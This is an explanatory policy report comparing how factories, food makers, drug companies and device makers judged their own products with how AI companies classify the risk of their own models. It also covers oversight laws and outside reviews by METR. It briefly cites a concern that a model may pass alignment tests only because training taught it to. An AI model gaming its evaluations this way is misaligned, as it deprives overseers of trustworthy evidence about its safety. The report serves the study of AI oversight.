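In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly reports from an outside environmental auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. According to UChicago Urban Labs, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the state's pollution regulator recognised that the reports were unreliable and sought out researchers in 2009 to help reform the system.

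Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the reform over two years at 473 factories. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 factories entered the new system and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The researchers chose at random which factories would change, so any later difference between the two groups very probably came from the reform, which had four parts:

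- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from an independent agency returned to a random sample of factories, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reports.

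Under the old system, auditors paid by the factories reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, the same pattern that economists found in American fuel-economy ratings. Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

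Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where the reform applied. At those factories, their pay no longer depended on the factory and someone might check their readings. Because the same people reported differently under the two systems, the reform can't have worked only by attracting more honest auditors.

The factories then cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from those that had polluted most. A factory that could no longer buy a favourable report had more reason to clean up. AI companies might likewise respond to stricter assessment by building better safeguards, although the experiment can't show that they would.

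The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence than the European or New York cases that assessors are more lenient toward those who pay them, because the researchers assigned the reform at random. But they introduced most of it as a package, so the results can't show how much each part contributed. Central payment alone might have achieved little if nobody had re-checked the readings. The experiment also compared two ways of paying auditors, not different levels of competition between factories, so it is better evidence that self-interest causes leniency than that competition increases it.

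### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies have at least as much control over their tests as European carmakers had. They can choose the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and often the score that counts as dangerous. Each choice may be defensible, but together they can make the model look safer than it is. In Europe, the gap between test results and real-world emissions grew for years under the same basic test, so comparing versions of the rules would not have revealed it.

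A carmaker gained from almost every gram of CO2 it could cut from its test results, because the EU limited the average emissions of its new cars and many taxes rose with emissions. An AI company, by contrast, gains from a lower danger score mainly when its model is close to a threshold. Its tests of clearly harmless or clearly dangerous models should therefore be less biased than the European emissions figures were.

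The main difference is that a car's emissions can be measured on the road after the car goes on sale. The ICCT found the gap using only fuel records and distances, and Europe now collects such data from millions of cars. An AI model's ability to help with a biological weapon can be observed in real use only if someone misuses the model, and even then the public may not learn what it contributed.

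The EU also sets its emission limits in law as numbers. A carmaker could influence the measurement but couldn't count 140 grams as 130, and it has to persuade legislators to get an easier formula for plug-in hybrids. An AI company can rewrite its own threshold or reinterpret the existing wording. AI classifications can therefore become lenient in more ways than the European emissions figures could, and outsiders have fewer ways to measure that leniency.

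Re-checks would be easier to transfer to AI, and some researchers have proposed the Gujarat design for AI assessments. A factory's smoke changes from week to week, so it is harder to tell a false reading from an outdated one, but a company can keep an exact copy of an AI model, so a second tester can examine the same model the company tested. That tester would need to vary the conditions as well as repeat the company's test, because Volkswagen's cars would have passed the standard test however often someone repeated it.

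## What happened when drug, device and food makers judged their own products?

American drug makers test their own products, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the data and decides whether the results are good enough. The FDA also decides on most new medical devices, though it often asks only whether a device is similar enough to an older one. Food makers have far more freedom, because a company can declare a new additive safe and start selling it without telling the FDA. AI companies are closer to food makers, since they run the tests and judge the results themselves.

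### Food additives

Since 1958, American law has required FDA approval for food additives, but it exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). Legislators were thinking of ingredients such as salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar, according to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, a legal history of food safety review. But the FDA lets manufacturers judge for themselves whether the exemption applies, even to a new chemical.

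A manufacturer may send the FDA a notice explaining why it judges a substance safe, but doesn't have to. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) describes how, if the FDA has doubts, the manufacturer can ask the agency to stop reviewing the notice and then sell the substance anyway.

The FDA used to check these judgments more thoroughly, according to *Secret Ingredients*, a news article on the system. In the late 1960s, researchers found that a sweetener on the GRAS list caused cancer in rodents, and President Nixon ordered a review of the whole list. In the early 1970s, the FDA began publishing the requests that companies chose to send it, inviting comments, and then affirming or denying that the substance was safe. In 1997, it proposed to review notices internally instead, citing a lack of staff and money. The best reply a company can now get is a letter stating that the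 FDA has "no questions" and has not made its own determination.

By 2011, about 4,650 GRAS substances were allowed in American food. According to an *Erratum* (2013) to the same article, the FDA had judged 944 of them safe, a panel run by the flavour industry's trade association had judged 2,702, and individual manufacturers had judged an estimated 1,000.

In 2013, Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 notices that companies had voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012, to see whose safety judgment each company had relied on. Matouskova and colleagues did the same for 403 later notices.

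| Who made the safety judgment | 1997–2012 | 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22% | 30% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer hired | 13% | 13% |
| An expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants | 64% | 57% |

In all 451 cases, the people who made the judgment worked for the manufacturer or were chosen by it or its consultants. At least one of the same ten people sat on 225 of the 290 panels, and one person sat on 128, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013).

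A defender of the system, quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, replied that the critics should be pleased to see such an eminent toxicologist on so many panels. Experience is a good reason to hire someone, but it doesn't fully explain why seven people filled 46% of the panel seats between 2015 and 2020. Manufacturers had plenty of other experts to choose from, since more than a hundred shared the remaining seats. An expert who often found additives unsafe would probably not be hired so often.

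In 2017, the FDA issued draft guidance on avoiding conflicts of interest in these panels. The guidance was voluntary, so companies faced no penalty for ignoring it. Matouskova and colleagues found that none of the panels from the next three years followed it. At one consulting firm, a managing partner often sat on panels that her firm had organised, which the guidance strongly discourages.

These studies show who made the judgments but not whether the judgments were wrong. Nobody independently re-tested the additives the way engineers re-measured the factories' smoke in Gujarat. The accounting experiments described earlier suggest that such close ties would bias the experts, but they don't show how many unsafe additives reached the market as a result. The notices also cover only the cases that companies were willing to show the FDA, and the cases they didn't submit could be worse.

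#### The proposed rule

In March 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ways to end self-declaration. The rule the FDA proposed on 11 August 2026 would not end it. Companies would have to send the FDA a notice but would not need its approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026). Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* points out that a company could start selling a substance before sending the notice and keep selling it during the FDA's review. FDA officials confirmed in October that the exemption from approval would stay, according to Sherman's *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (2026).

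Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) explains that companies would only have to submit the basic facts and uses of substances already on sale. They would have a year to use this shorter form. If a company sent no notice, the FDA would consider that when choosing which substances to review, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, welcomed the proposal but complained that it lacked clear enforcement and left a major gap for the thousands of chemicals already in food. CSPI (2026) also urged New York's governor to sign a stricter state bill.

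The public can comment until 9 December, and the final rule may face a court challenge. The FDA used to say it had no authority to require these notices, as a food lawyer notes in Morrison Foerster's *Proposed Food Additive Reporting Would Upend Decades of Voluntary Disclosure* (2026). If the rule survives, food makers will be roughly where the leading AI companies are now, still judging the safety of their own products but disclosing that they have done so.

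### Antidepressant trials

A drug company must give the FDA its plan for a trial before the trial starts, and must report the results of all its main trials to get a drug approved. It can't hide a failed trial from the agency. But doctors mostly read medical journals, and the company has much more control over what appears there.

In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues used this difference to measure bias by comparing the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published versions. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) restates the results alongside newer ones. The FDA considered half of the 74 trials successful, and almost all of those were published in journals. Of the 37 others, only 4 were published with a conclusion that matched the FDA's. The rest were either never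 published or published in a way that made the drug look effective.

The drugs worked better than a placebo, but by less than the journals suggested. The average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third more. For fluoxetine (Prozac), the benefit was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, and for nefazodone it was 41% smaller, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

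A company can make a drug look more effective than it is without falsifying anything. Suppose it runs ten trials of equal size. In five, patients on the drug improve by 4 points more than patients on a placebo, and in the other five there is no difference. The average benefit is 2 points. If the company publishes only the five successful trials, every published number is correct, but readers will think the benefit is 4 points.

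An AI company could do the same by running a test under several conditions and publishing only some of the scores. Anthropic's August risk report is the closest match among the earlier cases, because METR read about the company's doubts over its pace of progress and the public did not.

Sponsors can also influence research in ways other than selective publication. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with studies that companies didn't fund. The company-funded studies were about 27% more likely to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Part of it may be innocent, because companies have good reason to fund trials of products they expect to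 succeed. But a company can also compare its product with a weak rival treatment, and the trial will still look well run.

### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA doesn't sell the products it reviews, but it can be short of time. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees towards the cost of its reviews, and in return it has agreed to deadlines. By 2008, it was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, and the fees covered about half the cost of reviewing them.

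That March, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of whether these deadlines led to worse decisions. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. This happened to 14% of drugs approved shortly before the deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA then found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before the deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

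The difference was still large, but it depended on so few drugs that a handful of missed black box warnings could change it a good deal. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five of the warnings, and said the FDA had missed many as well.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) revisited the question with more data and found that approvals clustered just before deadlines, and that those late approvals were again linked to more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this dataset also contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected both problems, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so the reply came partly from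 the agency under criticism, but the errors his side had found in 2008 were real.

Later studies mostly support Carpenter. Among 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety problems, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05 (PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reproduces the figures). But the same study also suggests another explanation, that simple cases go through quickly while difficult drugs, which are riskier anyway, take until the deadline. Treatments that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest, though they should have had the most if haste were the only cause.

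*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly gets around this difficulty by using approval dates. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, even though regulators have no formal deadlines then. Drugs approved in those periods had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. There is no obvious reason why more dangerous drugs would come up for approval at those times.

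The evidence that deadlines make drug reviews worse is therefore fairly good but not conclusive. If deadlines do have this effect, assessors can become more lenient when short of time, even with no financial interest in the product. A company that gives testers a few days before a planned launch adds that pressure to its own interest in a favourable result.

### Devices cleared by similarity

A company can sell many kinds of medical device in the United States by showing the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, rather than proving from scratch that it is safe. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that the new device has to be at least as safe and effective as the predicate. But the predicate may itself have reached the market through its similarity to an older device.

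*Left to Their Own Devices* describes one such chain. In 1995, the FDA cleared a computerised test for illicit drugs. In 2005, it cleared software that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, as equivalent to the drug test. In 2008, it cleared a test that identifies where in the body a tumour began, as equivalent to the autoimmune software. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but the drug test's accuracy is very weak evidence that the tumour test is accurate. Critics call this kind of chain predicate creep.

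Long chains of predicates are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes (sheets that surgeons use to support weak tissue) that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited a single predicate, but the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165.

A predicate, the older device to which a new one is compared, can also turn out to be unsafe. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* estimates that about 4.3% of devices cite a recalled predicate. It also reports that the FDA has never clearly defined some of the terms used to judge equivalence, so its reviewers apply them inconsistently. Words like "meaningful" cause the same problem in AI companies' thresholds.

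Clearance by similarity has a sensible purpose. Ten years of surgical use provides evidence that no short trial could, and requiring a full trial for every small improvement would keep better devices from patients. Researchers disagree about whether the method is unsound in general or only for high-risk and complex devices. The mesh study doesn't settle this, because it counted the earlier devices each clearance could be traced back to and didn't measure injuries.

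AI companies make a similar comparison when they judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. Many small increases can add up to a large one, as with the chains of devices and the earlier example of ten 5% increases. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 or 2023, guards against this, but competitor clauses let the baseline move again.

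The AI comparison is in some ways looser than the one for devices. A device maker has to name its predicate and persuade the FDA that the new device is at least as safe. An AI company can decide for itself to accept slightly more risk than a rival's model poses, even though it may know little about that model. But marginal risk has one justification that device clearance lacks. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, one more such model may add little harm, whereas a faulty mesh injures the patient who receives it, however many are already on sale.

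### Did makers and regulators become more lenient?

The clearest loosening over time is in the FDA's checks on food additives between the 1970s and 1997. But the FDA itself loosened them and cited a staff shortage, so this is poor evidence about competition. In the notices studied, the share of safety judgments made by manufacturers' own employees also rose, from 22% to 30%, but everyone else who made these judgments had a tie to the manufacturer too. Standards could slip a little with each generation in a chain of similar devices, but none of these studies measured whether they did.

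The sponsorship and deadline findings show bias, but not whether it changed over time. They compare company-funded studies with others, or rushed approvals with unhurried ones, and would look the same if the bias had been equally strong every year.

The bias has become smaller for antidepressants. In 2022, Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

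| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average benefit in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average benefit in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The study found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs. Six of the unsuccessful trials were never published, and five of those tested vilazodone. Two more were published only in a joint paper, which accounted for patients who dropped out in a different way and so made two failures look like a success.

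Drug companies still had as much reason to exaggerate, but hiding a trial had become harder. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that companies had not registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in reducing bias, though bad publicity and lawsuits over antidepressants may have caused much of the drop anyway. Enforcement was weak, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. Four drugs are also a small sample, and one company's decision about vilazodone accounts for much of the remaining bias.

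Canadian data provide a rough check on whether a regulator's standards slipped. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of the drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 later left the market for safety reasons. The rate did not differ between the four five-year periods, as one would expect if the regulator was equally strict throughout. But from 1998 to 2011, reports of side effects rose about ninefold while prescriptions only doubled. Doctors may have become better at reporting, or the regulator may have approved riskier drugs and been slower to withdraw them. The withdrawal rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

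## What do laws and outside reviewers now check?

California, New York and the European Union expect the leading AI companies to have safety frameworks but let each company classify its own models, much as the FDA's proposed rule would let food makers judge their own additives.

### Three sets of rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new model. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In Europe, the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can show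 it complies by signing the Code of Practice and giving its framework to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | European Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The company | The company | The company, within the Code's criteria |
| Who makes the determination? | The company | The company | The company |
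| May a company weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days | Yes, on terms modelled on California's | Yes, if it gives the AI Office the new version and its reasons |
| Who can contradict the company? | The attorney general, in court, over a false statement or a broken framework | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The AI Office, which can test a model itself; the Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
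| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

SB 53 does little to restrict a lenient classification, as the invented model Heron illustrates. Heron scored 70 on a biological test with a cut-off of 60. If OpenAI raised the cut-off to 75, it might not have to tell anyone, because its framework doesn't contain the cut-offs. If the framework did contain them, OpenAI would have 30 days to publish the change, and Heron could be on sale by then. OpenAI's framework also allows it to keep the cut-off and discount the result.

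The company would be in much more trouble if it reported a score of 55. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. It is less clear how the ban applies to a true statement that makes a company sound surer than it is.

The California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that the law was limited, writing that it intended to create more transparency but that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". Earlier California proposals required outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, but the final law does not.

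New York could become stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state regulator's powers to write and enforce rules as broad, so the regulator may be able to add detail without a new law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists penalties as a difference between New York's law and California's, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same cap for both states, $1 million per violation. In December 2025, the governor's office had announced penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

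The European Code restricts companies more than either state law. A signatory must define its risk tiers in measurable terms, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. It must also have qualified outsiders test the model, unless it can't find any or the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed. Small increases in risk could accumulate through the second exemption, as with medical devices cleared for their similarity to earlier devices. The signatory still chooses where its tiers begin, and it doesn't have to publish more than a summary of its framework.

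The penalties differ even more than the duties. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company took in $1 million, California's maximum fine, about every 26 minutes. Europe's maximum, 3% of yearly revenue, would be $600 million. If regulators had a one in ten chance of catching a violation, the expected fine would be at most $100,000 in California and $60 million in Europe. Only the European fine is comparable to the cost of delaying a major model.

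There has been little enforcement by which to judge these rules. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, and the Commission could not fine AI developers under the EU rules until August 2026. In California, the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the best-known complaint, which concerns GPT-5.3-Codex. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

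### Anthropic's two policies

A law that fines companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less, and Gallagher accuses Anthropic of responding this way. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document "significantly thinner" because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where California can't enforce them.

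When Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework would be used to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where this went beyond the law. This is a reasonable defence of having two documents, since a company that risks a fine for every ambitious promise may stop making them. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold.

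But the arrangement also let Anthropic avoid one of the law's few checks on companies weakening their rules. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two months later, it did not have to justify the change under SB 53, because the promise was in its voluntary policy. It published a long explanation anyway, but a less open company could have made the same change without explaining it.

Gallagher's criticism also applies to proposals for independent audits. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is thin and therefore easy to follow.

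### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Since SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, reviewers in the United States mostly work on terms they negotiate with the companies. METR has published the most informative reviews, and its terms varied considerably during 2026.

| Review | What METR saw | What the companies could block | What they removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (February–March) | Internal models, their reasoning and private evidence | Disclosure of private evidence | Nothing else important, except where METR noted it |
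| Anthropic's August report, on misalignment (published 20 October) | The internal version of the report | Any part of the review, or all of it | Nothing |
| Anthropic's pace of AI research (published 5 November) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk from AI agents that the four companies used internally. METR first wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then approved which private evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control.

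The October terms were much worse for METR because Anthropic could veto the whole review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did not use the veto. METR changed some wording and improved part of its method after hearing from the company, but kept all its conclusions. Even so, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked.

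By November, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended on it. Anthropic removed far more than in October, but METR had also seen far more. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked on the assessment. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's independence, because a company that shows a reviewer very little has little to redact.

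Anthropic still controlled what METR could see. Brinsa reports that the company could decline individual requests, but that METR got more than it expected and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and what its staff said. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

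Elected representatives could not see the evidence either. On 27 November, the chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science wrote to Anthropic about METR's report and the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that it would not provide the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Mowshowitz, who thought the redactions were worth accepting to get the report at all, wants the US Congress to subpoena the unredacted version.

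The concern about rivals is plausible, since details of how Anthropic sped up its research could help them do the same. But that concern doesn't explain why a committee could not have read the evidence in confidence.

#### Who counts as independent?

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. It linked the announcement to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

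Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator include expertise and independence. An evaluator should not own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially. Accenture is a questionable fit because it agreed in 2025 to help its clients adopt Claude, and criticising Anthropic could put that business at risk.

METR is better placed, since it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of the company's models. But it needs access from developers, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having provided both access and free use of models. Any of them could stop inviting a reviewer whose conclusions it disliked, much as a driver in New York could avoid a garage that had failed their car. That risk did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic in November. Its methods still depend on some good faith from developers.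 After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR said its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

These reviews also came too late to change the decisions they examined. Anthropic published its conclusion about the pace of its research in August, and METR published its doubts in November. A late review can still make a company more careful next time.

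### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

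Korbak, who said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. An AI company has secrets that its staff should protect, even from a friendly evaluator. But the dismissals could weaken outside review even if OpenAI was justified, because employees who aren't sure what the rules permit may now tell METR less than they're allowed to.

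SB 53 would do little to reassure that employee. It protects staff responsible for safety when they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to a private evaluator. Companies that want evaluators to learn what their staff know could write down in advance what employees may share. Giving evaluators employee-like access also helps, because they can then look things up instead of waiting for someone to volunteer them.

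### Which gaps would the proposals close?

A company can be lenient in how it words a threshold, tests a model, interprets the results, or chooses safeguards. It can also leave a model out of the process. Most proposals for outside checks would address only some of these.

| Proposal | Wording | Testing | Interpretation | Safeguards | Models left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors check a company against its own framework | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
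| The same, with random assignment and central payment | No | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Licensed private bodies write the standards | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Government evaluators work inside companies | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| The government approves each release | Depends on its standard | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Not models used only internally |

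An audit against a company's own framework can show that the company broke a commitment, but not that the commitment was too weak. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally, the main features of the Gujarat reform, would make them more willing to report what they find. A fund that all the companies paid into could choose between METR, SecureBio and others, so that no company could drop an evaluator for criticizing it. This would work only if there were enough qualified evaluators, and they would still have to apply whatever thresholds the company had written.

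Licensed standard-setters would address the wording. Gallagher compares this arrangement to financial auditing, in which a nonprofit board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. For AI, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments define the results they want and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. If AI companies were free to pick the most lenient body, the problem of the New York garages could return. To prevent that, the government would have to check the bodies' work or assign them to companies itself.

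Evaluators inside a company could see how hard its staff had tried to bring out a model's abilities, and whether the staff had disregarded some scores. They could also learn about unreleased models. But unless they could overrule the company, it could listen to them and still make the same decision.

Three federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December 2026.

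- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how the regulator judged each case.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would take the final decision away from the company, but a model can speed up AI research inside a company that never releases it.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, which would increase the share of the harm that a company bears after a missed call. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

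None of the three would override stronger state laws. In March 2026, by contrast, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirements for safety frameworks, Gallagher reports.

Amodei has also called for legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Rules that apply to every company would reduce the pressure to classify models leniently, because a company that declared its model had reached a danger threshold would lose fewer customers to rivals. Voluntary review can't do this, because it puts only the companies that agree to it at a disadvantage.

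### The case against detailed standards in law

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued that SB 53 may be better because it doesn't prescribe what a framework should contain. In Gallagher's summary, Ball's argument is that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead.

The history of the frameworks partly supports this argument. Anthropic's models became too capable for its quick biology tests, and METR's longest tasks stopped giving reliable measurements within about a year. If a legislature had written those tests into law in 2024, companies might now have to run uninformative tests and could cite the results as official evidence of safety. A company might also spend its effort on the required test instead of a better one.

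Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is not yet developed enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor needs a clear claim to check, but companies rarely make structured claims about whether people could lose control of their models, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on the test. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence about risk so that researchers can work out what a sound standard would be.

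Gallagher concedes that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but says companies haven't written them well either. Ball's argument is strong against writing a particular test or score into law, but much weaker against letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has reached a threshold, because an outside assessor can change tests as quickly as a company can.

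Some legal duties would also stay useful after the tests change. A law could require companies to record their cut-offs before testing, publish every score that isn't dangerous to reveal, and announce a weaker rule before releasing a model under it. SB 53 already makes companies justify material changes to their frameworks. Legislators wouldn't need expertise in virology to extend that duty to cut-offs and voluntary policies, or to require notice before a change rather than within 30 days afterward.
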